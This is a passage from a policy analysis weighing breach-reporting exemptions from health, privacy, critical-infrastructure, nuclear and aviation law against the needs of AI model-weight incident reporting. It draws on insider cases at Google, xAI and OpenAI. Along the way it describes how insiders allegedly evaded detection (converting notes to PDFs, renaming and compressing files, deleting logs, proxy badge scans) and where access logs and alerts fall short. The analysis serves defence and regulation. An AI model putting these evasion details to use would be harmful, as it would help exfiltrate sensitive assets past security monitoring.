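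The rule also covers an employee who later stops acting in good faith. An organization decides whether an exception applies when it discovers and evaluates the event. If the billing employee kept the email and sold its contents a year later, the hospital would have to assess the sale as a separate incident. Under an AI version of this rule, a developer could exempt an evaluator's mistake and still assess any later misuse of what she saw as a new incident.

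### California's test of purpose

California's data breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, has a shorter exemption. According to the text on FindLaw, a good-faith acquisition of personal information by an employee or agent "for the purposes of the person or business" is not a breach if the information "is not used or subject to further unauthorized disclosure". The clause dates from the original 2002 act, and Steptoe's copy of that act includes the same exemption for state agencies.

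The acquisition does not have to be unintentional. An employee who deliberately opened a customer database outside her assignment to fix an urgent fault would probably qualify in California, because she did it for the business. The nurse who looked up the film star would not qualify, because she was not doing it for her employer.

The proviso is harder to apply. Read literally, "not used" would end the exemption as soon as the employee used the information to fix the fault, so the exemption would cover very little. A court would more likely take it to mean not used for some other purpose. Legislators who borrow the clause for AI could avoid the problem by writing "misused" instead.

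The exemption matters more in California than a similar clause would in many states, because California's law has no harm threshold, as DWT's *California* summary notes. If an unauthorized person acquires unencrypted personal information, the business must notify the affected resident even if it expects no harm. Since January 2026, businesses have had 30 calendar days from discovery to do so, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). For personal data breaches, California keeps out trivial reports through an exemption that depends on who acquired the data and why. Its rule for AI weights instead uses a harm threshold and has no insider exemption.

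Unlike HIPAA, the section doesn't expressly require the business to prove good faith or record why it applied the exemption. If the business wrongly decides that an employee was acting on its behalf, its customers and the state may never learn about the access.

### Attacks that the owner requested

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in 16 sectors, such as energy, finance and health care, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The duty isn't yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent its final rule for White House review on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*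 (2026). The details below come from the April 2024 proposal and may change, except for the exclusions that Congress wrote into the act.

Congress told CISA to exclude from its reporting requirements any incident that someone causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner or operator specifically asked for. The typical case is a penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own network. If the testers accidentally take down a payment system, the company wouldn't have to report the failure. JD Supra's *CISA Issues Proposed Regs on Cyber* gives harm caused by such a test as its example.

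This exemption is easier to check than HIPAA's or California's because the owner must have made a specific request. A contract or work order should exist before the test begins, and an investigator can compare it with what the testers did. Good faith is still required, but the exemption depends mainly on the owner's consent.

The exclusion doesn't cover people who look for flaws without an invitation. HackerOne's *Report Smarter, Not Harder* welcomes the exclusion of requested tests but argues that companies will be less willing to work with independent researchers if an uninvited discovery can trigger a report. HackerOne has a stake in this because it runs programmes in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Its argument applies to a stranger who finds AI weights on an open server and warns the developer. Although she acted in good faith, a report would be about the open server.

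CIRCIA has no general good-faith exemption for employees. Whether an incident must be reported depends on how serious it is and whether someone acted "without lawful authority". Under the proposed rule, if a gap in access controls gave an employee administrative powers she shouldn't have had, the unauthorized access alone would not be reportable. The incident could become reportable if it led to a substantial loss of confidentiality or another serious effect.

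Under the proposal, a company needn't report an incident that it knows resulted from lawful activity. But if the effects are serious enough and the company reasonably believes that someone may have acted without authority, it must report before confirming the cause. CISA argued that waiting for confirmation would greatly undermine its ability to spot trends and warn other potential victims. A hospital has up to 60 days to find out whether an employee opened a file by mistake, while a company with a 72-hour deadline may have to file before it can verify the employee's explanation, and correct the report later.

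### Recording every breach, reporting some

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach broadly, as a security failure that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. An employee's honest mistake can therefore be a breach, and good intentions alone don't exempt it from the regulation.

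The organization must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must usually tell the people concerned as well. It must also record the facts, the effects and its response for every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the authority can check its decision.

The 2021 guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, include an example of a breach that a company should record but need not report to the authority or the customers. An insurance agent received a spreadsheet with faulty settings that let him see the details of about two dozen customers who were not his. He was the only recipient and had a duty of professional secrecy. He told the company at once and confirmed in writing that he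 had deleted the file, which held contact and policy details but nothing especially sensitive.

Under HIPAA, a similar mistake would probably not be a breach, although the organization would still have to document why. Under the GDPR, it is a breach that carries a small duty. The practical difference is slight in this case, but the GDPR doesn't require the organization to decide whether the agent was honest before deciding whether the event counts as a breach. His honesty is instead one reason to think the risk is low, along with the small number of customers and the deletion.

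Authorities enforce the duty to keep records. In 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for being late to report a flaw that had exposed users' private posts, and for documenting the breach inadequately.

US nuclear-security rules also separate reporting from recording. A nuclear plant operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quickly of the most serious events, within about 15 minutes if an attack is under way. The operator has longer to report less serious events and only has to log others, within 24 hours of discovering them.

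Whether an operator reports an event or just logs it can depend on the state of the plant's defences. Suppose an alarm on a door to a protected area fails, so that someone could get in undetected. The operator must notify the Commission unless a substitute, such as a guard, was in place in time, in which case it logs the failure. The operator can apply this rule without knowing anyone's intent, and the rule covers weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

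### Protecting the pilot who reports

Pilots and air traffic controllers know about near-collisions and misread instructions that leave no other trace, but they may stay silent if they could lose their licence for reporting them. Exempting such events from reporting would have made it even harder for aviation regulators to learn about them.

Since 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots and others in US aviation send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive a fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days of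 the violation, or of learning about it, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The aviation system protects people who act in good faith in return for reporting what happened. Under HIPAA and California law, the organization doesn't have to report an incident if the person acted in good faith. Both approaches spare someone who makes an honest mistake, but only the aviation system gives outsiders a way to learn from it.

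The number of reports suggests that protection from punishment encourages people to report. NASA has collected more than two million, though it warns that a voluntary system can't show how often a problem occurs. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment for air traffic controllers. The national provider, Naviair, said that it received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The same reform made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. There was also no control group, and more reports don't prove that flights became safer. Still, a rise that large suggests that controllers had previously left a lot unreported.

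### What the exemptions achieved

No published study appears to have evaluated whether the HIPAA workforce exception or the California exemption excludes only harmless events. Such a study would be hard to do with official data because exempt events are not reported. The documentation kept under HIPAA would help, but hospitals share it with HHS only if asked.

HIPAA's exceptions exempt some honest mistakes from reporting, but regulators still receive many reports of minor breaches. For 2022, HHS told Congress that it had received about 64,000 reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, and 626 reports of larger ones. The small breaches affected about four people each on average. Most fell under "unauthorized access or disclosure", a category that includes both employees looking at records out of curiosity and misaddressed letters, so the figures don't show how many breaches were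 by insiders.

There is better evidence that companies report more than they need to when a rule is unclear. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, a deputy head of the UK's data protection authority said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that they had nothing to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organizations to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

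CISA heard similar complaints at its public meetings on CIRCIA in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several participants expected the proposed definition of an incident to flood the agency with low-value information. These participants included companies that would have to file the reports, and they were predicting the effects of a rule that was not yet in force. CISA repeatedly asked them for specific wording and objective criteria, which suggests that it would find an exemption based on motive less useful than one based on facts it can check.

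Regulators have acted against hospitals whose staff looked at patient records out of curiosity, even when no information left the hospital. In 2011 the health system of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) paid $865,500 to settle an HHS investigation into employees who had repeatedly looked at patients' records without a work reason. A year earlier, a federal judge sentenced a former UCLA researcher, Huping Zhou, to four months in prison. After learning that he would lose his job, Zhou had opened patient records hundreds of times, many of them belonging to celebrities. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga Hospital €460,000 after dozens of staff looked at a celebrity's file. The authority faulted the hospital for not checking its access logs often enough. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

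In a more recent case, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state reported its own breach to HHS, saying that 23 security guards had used their logins to read the records of 419 people without a job-related reason. The hospital settled for $240,000 in 2023. Because the guards had valid logins, a rule that exempted everyone with technical permission to open a file might have kept the case from HHS. HIPAA's exemption did not cover the guards because they opened the records deliberately and not as part of their jobs.

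But these are cases that somebody discovered. The UCLA investigation began with complaints on behalf of two celebrity patients, who had reason to suspect that staff had looked at their files. If an employee snooped in a neighbour's file and the hospital passed it off as an honest mistake, the case would probably never appear in this record.

### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

When an employee reads a patient's medical record, the hospital can identify the patient and notify her, and she can complain, ask who saw the file or watch for misuse. If someone copies the weights of a dangerous model, the people at risk are whoever the thief or a later buyer decides to attack. The developer can't know who they are, so an AI incident report goes to an authority.

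One of HHS's reasons for its exceptions is weaker when reports go to an authority instead of patients. HHS feared that patients would become anxious or stop reading their notices, but an authority can employ people to sort reports. It can still receive too many, but only a small number of companies train the most capable AI models. By comparison, CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

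Nobody can recall copied model weights, just as a hospital can't make an employee forget a patient's diagnosis. The two cases differ more in how far the harm can spread. A one per cent chance that someone has compromised a single patient's file may justify sending no notice, but the same chance that a stranger has the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon would justify calling the authorities immediately. An AI rule that copied HIPAA's "low probability" test would therefore need to account for how dangerous the model is.

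Viewing model weights is less harmful than viewing medical records. Reading a diagnosis is itself an invasion of privacy, whereas someone who opens a weights file sees only billions of numbers that mean nothing to her. The damage comes from copying the file, altering it or taking it elsewhere. An exemption for accidental viewing would therefore be less risky for weights than for health records, but an exemption for accidental copying would be riskier.

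Patients also provide a check on how hospitals classify events, as at UCLA, because they can grow suspicious and complain. No one plays that role for model weights, so unless a colleague speaks up or an auditor looks, only the developer will know that it labelled an event a good-faith mistake. HIPAA's requirement to document each use of an exception would therefore matter more for weights than in medicine. California's clause would be a poor model because it doesn't expressly require any record.

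The HIPAA workforce exception could apply to model weights if it covered only accidental viewing and the developer could show that no copy remained outside its controls. HIPAA's exception for information that the recipient could not have kept might work even better, because a developer may have network records showing how much data moved, while a hospital has to judge whether a patient had time to read a page. If a contractor connected to a one-terabyte file and only a few megabytes were transferred, he can't have obtained a working copy.

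HIPAA's exception for disclosures between authorized colleagues would be too broad for AI incident reporting. HHS applies it to two people who may each see some records, even if they may not see the same kinds and work at different sites across the country. Under a similar rule, a researcher at an AI developer who may open only one small model could receive the weights of the most dangerous one without a report, as long as she didn't misuse them. This would defeat the purpose of limiting which models each employee can access.

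California's test of purpose has a similar weakness. An engineer who copies weights to her home computer to work over the weekend is acting for the purposes of the business, so under California's wording the copying would not be a breach unless someone misused or disclosed the file. But her home computer is much easier to break into than the developer's servers, and by the time a thief disclosed the file, it would be too late to protect it. For weights, the exemption would have to end when the file left the systems approved to hold it, whatever the engineer's purpose.

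CIRCIA's exclusion for requested tests carries over well to AI security incidents, as long as the developer applies it to the test and not to everything that goes wrong during the test. If a developer hires a firm to try to steal its weights and the firm succeeds, the authority learns little from a report of unauthorized theft, because the developer authorized the attempt. But if the testers leave the stolen copy on an unprotected server, the developer has lost control of its weights and should have to report that, even though it invited the testers.

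HIPAA and California law also excuse organizations from giving notice when the exposed data are encrypted, though California's exemption does not apply if the intruder may also have obtained the key. A similar exemption for model weights would depend on a technical fact rather than a person's state of mind. A lost drive that holds strongly encrypted weights and no key would not need to be reported as urgently as one that holds a usable file.

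The graded systems would need the least adjustment to work for AI. Like a developer of dangerous models, a nuclear plant guards something that could harm people who have no connection with it, and neither can notify victims in advance. Nuclear operators report uncovered gaps to the regulator and log covered ones. The same rule would work for a misconfigured weights server, and nobody would have to judge the engineer's motives. Aviation's protection for people who report their own mistakes would also fit, since an evaluator who opens the wrong folder may be the only person who knows.

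### Personal data in training sets

Privacy laws can apply directly to personal data in a training set, so there is little need for an analogy. The GDPR covers personal data whether a company uses it to send bills or to train a model. California's law covers any business that operates in the state and owns or licenses the kinds of computerized personal information the law lists. HIPAA is narrower. It would cover an AI developer that handled patient records as a hospital's contractor, but not one that found medical details in text from the web.

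Suppose a worker at an outside firm grades chatbot conversations for a developer and opens the wrong batch, in which users give their names and describe their illnesses. She notices and closes it. Under California law, she is probably the developer's agent, and she acquired the information in good faith for its business, so there is no breach to report. Under the GDPR, the developer would record the event but probably wouldn't have to notify anyone if it could establish that she had kept nothing. These results make as much sense for a training set as for a customer database, and there would be no reason for a new AI law to change them.

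If the worker had instead left the batch on a public server by mistake and strangers had downloaded it, the California exemption would not cover the downloads, because it applies only to acquisition by an employee or agent. An exemption for weights should have the same limit, so that a developer cannot use an engineer's good faith to avoid reporting a stranger's download.

The exemptions are easier to apply to AI developers than the notice requirements are. A hospital has its patients' addresses, but a developer that collected text from millions of web pages may not know how to reach the people whose information it contains. California allows substitute notice when the business lacks contact details, more than 500,000 people are affected or the cost would exceed $250,000. The business then emails the people whose email addresses it has, posts a conspicuous notice on its website for at least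 30 days and informs major statewide media. Many people in a scraped data set would never learn that the notice applied to them.

Much training data falls outside these laws. California's definition of personal information covers a name combined with something sensitive, such as a social security number or medical information, or the login details for an online account. It excludes information that governments have lawfully made public. Even an expensive collection of expert answers to chemistry questions may contain no personal information. If an employee opens it by mistake, only the developer could lose anything, and it already knows about the access. An exemption would do no harm there, but privacy law gives no reason to require a report anyway. The exception is data that would help someone build a dangerous model or weapon. The risk then again falls on people outside the company, and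 nuclear security is a closer comparison than medical records.

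## Deliberate misuse by insiders, and what access records can show

If in-scope access were exempt, the developer would decide, mostly from its own records, whether an insider had kept to her task. Three recent cases at US companies show how such decisions might go when the insider is accused of theft or spying. Linwei Ding stole documents about chips and data centres from Google, xAI accused an engineer of copying confidential files, and prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of recording conversations. Model weights do not appear to have been taken in any of these cases.

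### Linwei Ding and Google's chip documents

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He therefore had a valid login and a work reason to open at least some of the files he took.

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account. The March 2024 indictment says he pasted their contents into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a custom networking card. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, reports give different totals because the first indictment counted more than 500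 files, a later one counted more than 1,000, and the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own.

Google did not notice these uploads at the time. According to the indictment, it first questioned Ding in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, said he had no intention of leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first and almost eight months after the last.

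Google could not have reported the earlier uploads before it knew about them, with or without an exemption. Once it knew, an exemption limited to in-scope access would not have applied, because Ding's job did not require him to send the files to a personal account, even if it required him to read them.

An exemption for good faith alone might have caused a delay earlier in December. Ding had a plausible explanation and had signed a declaration, so Google could have classified the new uploads as an honest mistake. Suppose a law had required Google to report stolen documents within 72 hours. Counting from 8 December, when it questioned him, Google would have had to report by the 11th. With a good-faith exemption, it might not have reported until the 29th, by which time Ding had resigned and booked a flight to China.

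In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August but left the trade secret convictions in place. He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

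### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California in August 2025. Li had helped develop and train Grok, the company's chatbot, and his work gave him access to confidential technical material.

In its complaint, xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. He had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The company also accused him of renaming files, compressing them before the upload, and deleting his browser history and system logs. It described the material as trade secrets about its AI technology but didn't publicly identify it as model weights.

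xAI said it found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of logs from software that watches for data leaving the company. According to the complaint, Li admitted taking files when xAI's representatives met him on 14 August. The company said it later found other material that he had not disclosed.

If xAI had been subject to a 72-hour reporting rule that covered these files, its deadline would have fallen on the day of that meeting. It would still have had to report under an exemption for in-scope access, at least if "access" did not include copying to private storage. But under a broader exemption for employees acting in good faith, xAI might have waited to hear Li's side before deciding whether it had anything to report.

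In September 2025 the court temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI too, and in February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. Neither ruling established that Li had stolen trade secrets.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025 and was a member of a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He worked in the company's San Francisco offices but was not authorized to enter a particular executive conference room or attend meetings there, according to the criminal complaint summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

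Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 Alfozan hid an encrypted audio recorder behind the room's television. They also say he used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms and their capacities, calendars, and where executives met outside partners, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. In a 23 November filing, they said his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, and that he appeared to have uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone contained a photograph of a confidential document that appeared to set out partnership terms, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

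OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month. OpenAI added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Its staff also found a similar device in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company said it had used its own AI models to help trace the recorder, and that it reported the matter to the FBI. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, but if prosecutors are right about the other recordings, some had been made weeks earlier.

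In October, during an investigation, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data. That is weaker than a finding that he took none. On the facts made public so far, none of the US incident laws or bills would have required a report, because their security triggers cover weights and the alleged target was conversations.

Even under a law that covered conversations, an exemption for in-scope access wouldn't have applied to the recording, because Alfozan had no permission to be in the room. His questions to the internal tool are harder to classify, since an employee might ask about a room's capacity to book a meeting. If OpenAI had noticed only these questions, it could easily have considered them in scope.

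On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors have asked the court to revoke the order, and a hearing is due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is set to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security sorts attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and places insiders in the third, alongside organized criminals.

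| Class | Typical attacker | Approximate upper limit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, with $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professional | One skilled person for several weeks, with $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people for several months, with $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, with $10 million |
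| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, with $1 billion |

An employee with $1,000 can belong in the third class because she already has access that a criminal group would need months to get. The classes can also overlap, since a government might bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of its agents hired, and so combine a state's resources with a valid login.

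RAND advises developers to limit how many people have access, keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems, and set up a programme against insider threats. Such a programme usually combines monitoring with background checks and a way for colleagues to raise concerns. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government programmes for vetting personnel, and include whistleblower protection in their strictest model of regulation. Vetting and whistleblowers can provide evidence about a person's loyalties that computer records don't contain.

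### How access controls create a record

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model's weights to a test server. A developer with good controls would use several measures to limit what she can do and record what she did:

- **Named accounts.** She logs in under her own name. If the whole team shared one account, the log would show only that someone on the team had opened the file.
- **Least privilege.** She has only the permissions her current task requires, and they expire when the task ends. If she tries to open another model, the system refuses and records the attempt.
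- **Approval by a second person.** A colleague must agree before she can copy the weights. Her request gives a reason, so there is a written account of the task from before the access took place.
- **Download limits.** The system caps how much data she can move out in a given period.
- **Alerts.** Software notifies the security team of unusual activity, such as a large transfer at night or an upload to a private account.

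Some developers already use these controls. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorize access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. But its security standard at the time was not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders.

With all these controls in place, the log might show that the engineer's account copied a one-terabyte file to server 14 at 10:05 on Tuesday, after a named colleague had approved the request. This is strong evidence of what moved, when, and how much. An auditor could compare the entry with her assignment and check whether the server was approved to hold weights.

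However, the log identifies an account, but not necessarily the person using it. While Ding was in China, he had an intern scan his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be at work, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google's door records correctly showed that the badge was scanned, but wrongly suggested that Ding was there. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems. Someone reading only the account names in a log of such a break-in could mistake the outsiders for employees.

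Records can also be incomplete. If Li deleted the logs on his laptop, as xAI alleges, only records kept elsewhere would have survived. Someone who photographs a screen or plants a recorder in a meeting room may leave no trace in the logs of access to model weights.

Download limits and alerts also work better for weights than for most other secrets. A collection of 100,000 graded answers, at two kilobytes each, would take up 200 megabytes. A one-terabyte weights file is 5,000 times larger, so an alert set to catch someone copying the weights would miss the theft of the entire collection. The developer could set a much lower limit for training data, but ordinary work would then trigger many more alerts. The amount of data moved is therefore less useful for deciding whether access to training data was harmless.

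### What records cannot show about purpose

A researcher who opens model weights to study them for her employer can produce the same log entries as one who opens them to help a rival. A dishonest researcher can also describe her assigned task truthfully in her access request and leave out what else she plans to do, so the written reason doesn't establish her intent.

Records can still provide evidence of purpose. If an engineer copies files unrelated to her work, changes their names and resigns three days later, it is hard to believe she made an honest mistake. But this inference depends on the whole pattern, and some of the evidence, such as her resignation, may appear only after the deadline for a report.

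Ding's case shows how hard it can be to prove purpose even with a long record. Prosecutors had his uploads, his business plans and his application to a Chinese government programme for attracting technology experts, and the jury concluded that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria found the evidence insufficient to show that Ding knew or intended this between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. The trade secret convictions still stood, so the judge's doubt was about whom Ding meant to benefit, not whether he stole the files. If a reporting rule depended on good faith, a developer wouldn't need to prove espionage, but it would have to judge the person's intent with less evidence and much less time.

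In the OpenAI case, too, investigators were still debating Alfozan's purpose weeks after the arrest. Prosecutors say he had frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and searched internally for information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says he has no covert ties to the Saudi government. Constantin (2026) notes in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that prosecutors did not initially allege that a foreign government had directed him.

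In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. About a week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade secret material on his computer. Tse still said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. These statements came more than six weeks after OpenAI had found the recorder, and the FBI had powers to search his devices that an employer doesn't have.

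An alert can't establish why someone accessed a system either. Suppose a hundred people create 25,000 log entries in a year, and one entry records a theft. If the software flags that entry and one per cent of the honest ones, the security team will receive about 250 false alerts and one real one. The team can investigate that many in a year, but since nearly all of them are false, unusual access justifies asking questions but doesn't prove bad faith.

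### Why broad permissions put almost everything in scope

Records of scope are useful only if the developer sets narrow limits. Internal access at OpenAI was much broader, according to a November 2026 Reuters account published by NDTV. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone who could access its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. In the past it had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-storage platform GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack.

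OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository did not contain all its code or critical details of its models, including their weights. One of Reuters' sources also said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. The account is therefore evidence of broad access to code and research documents, partly in the past, but not evidence that most employees could open the weights. The sources were unnamed, although they agreed on the main points.

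Suppose a developer has 50 projects and an engineer works on two of them. If her permissions cover only those two, the system refuses and records any attempt to open the other 48. If everyone can open every project, the system lets her in, and the developer can identify the access as out of scope only by comparing it with her assignment. But the assignment may be as vague as "improve our products", which could justify opening almost any of the 50.

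Broad access also makes suspicious behaviour harder to notice. When staff routinely read other teams' files, an engineer who does so to collect secrets appears to be doing the same thing as her colleagues. According to Reuters, the size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. An employee could use one to find in minutes what would otherwise have taken her weeks of conspicuous browsing.

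In 2019 the US Department of Justice accused two former Twitter employees of using their work credentials to obtain private information about users for Saudi Arabia. The information sought included email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth of people who had criticized the Saudi government. Prosecutors called this access unauthorized even though the employees had valid logins. An exemption that treated every working login as permission could have let the company call it authorized. Chatbot conversations kept as training data could be misused in the same way if every engineer could open them.

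Broad access has advantages. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and to encourage ideas that might lead to breakthroughs. An engineer fixing a fault may not know in advance which files she needs, and waiting for approval would slow her down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders cared more about moving fast than about being secure. However, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the alleged recording as a reason for AI companies to limit employees' access to sensitive information.

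In August, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. If this leads to narrower permissions, the company's records will distinguish in-scope access from overreach more clearly. Recorded violations may then rise for a time, because the system will refuse access it used to allow.

### How common insider incidents are

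No one appears to have published separate figures for insider incidents at AI developers. Surveys of other industries suggest that mistakes are more common than deliberate misuse, although the surveys define incidents differently.

The telecommunications company Verizon collects data on breaches from security firms, public agencies and other organizations. Its 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined 10,626 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year ending in October 2023. Insiders were involved in 35% of them, and 73% of those were errors, such as sending data to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse by insiders therefore made up at most about 9% of all breaches.

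The insider share had been about 20% the year before. Verizon attributed much of the growth in errors to new data from bodies that receive mandatory breach notifications. Honest mistakes may have been just as common earlier but missing from the data because nobody had to report them.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed staff at 349 organizations for its 2025 *Cost of Insider Risks Global Report*. They described 7,868 incidents, or about 23 per organization. Negligence or mistakes caused 55% of the incidents, malicious insiders 25%, and outsiders who had obtained an employee's credentials by theft or deception 20%. Incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. Every organization had experienced at least one serious insider incident, so the study can't show how common such incidents are among organizations in general. Its sponsor, DTEX, sells software for managing insider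 risk.

Deliberate misuse can also take a long time to discover. In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied 80 fraud cases in the US financial sector, most of them committed by insiders, and found that the fraud went on for an average of 32 months before the victim detected it. Banks can find fraud by checking where money has gone, but a developer whose weights have been copied still has the original and may not notice.

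Public cases undercount the real total because a case becomes public only if someone detects the misuse, the company recognizes it as deliberate, and the company then goes to the police, sues or makes an announcement. A company may prefer to dismiss the person quietly, particularly if it is about to sell shares to the public. If companies detected one in five thefts and disclosed one in four of those, three public cases would correspond to 60 real ones. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

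Public cases are also unrepresentative. Ding's appearance before investors in Beijing led Google to his earlier uploads, xAI says it found an unusual transfer, and OpenAI found a physical device. Each case involved something outside the person's ordinary work that could attract attention. A researcher who opened weights only when her task required it, and told a competitor what she learned, would give her employer far less to notice. The lack of public cases like hers is therefore weak evidence that an exemption for in-scope access would be safe.

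## Accidental exposure of weights and training data

In other industries honest mistakes seem to outnumber thefts, so a good-faith exemption would mostly apply to accidents. But companies use that word for quite different events:

- **Contained mistake.** An insider sees or opens something by mistake and it goes no further, as when the evaluator opens the wrong model's folder and closes it.
- **Accidental exposure.** An insider's error lets outsiders reach the material, as when the engineer's test server turns out to be open to the internet.
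- **Onward sharing.** Someone with legitimate access passes the material to people who have none. She usually does so on purpose, even if she means no harm, so it is an accident only from the developer's point of view.

In a contained mistake, only the person who made it has obtained anything, so the developer has nobody else to worry about if that person is honest. But when an engineer accidentally leaves a server open, anyone who connected to it may have obtained the weights, and the engineer's good faith doesn't indicate what a stranger will do with them. The same is true when an insider shares the weights with someone else.

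### An open link at Microsoft

In July 2020 AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link for downloading them. The link contained a digital key that was supposed to open only the models but opened the whole storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private files, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. They included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said the link exposed no customer data.

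Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for badly protected storage. It told Microsoft on 22 June, and Microsoft disabled the key two days later. By then the key had worked for almost three years. It was due to expire in October 2021, but the team extended it to 2051. The public learned of the incident on 18 September 2023, 88 days after Wiz reported it.

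Microsoft's own scan of public code had flagged this link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. A developer applying a good-faith exemption would make similar judgements about its own alerts, and outsiders would seldom hear about its mistakes.

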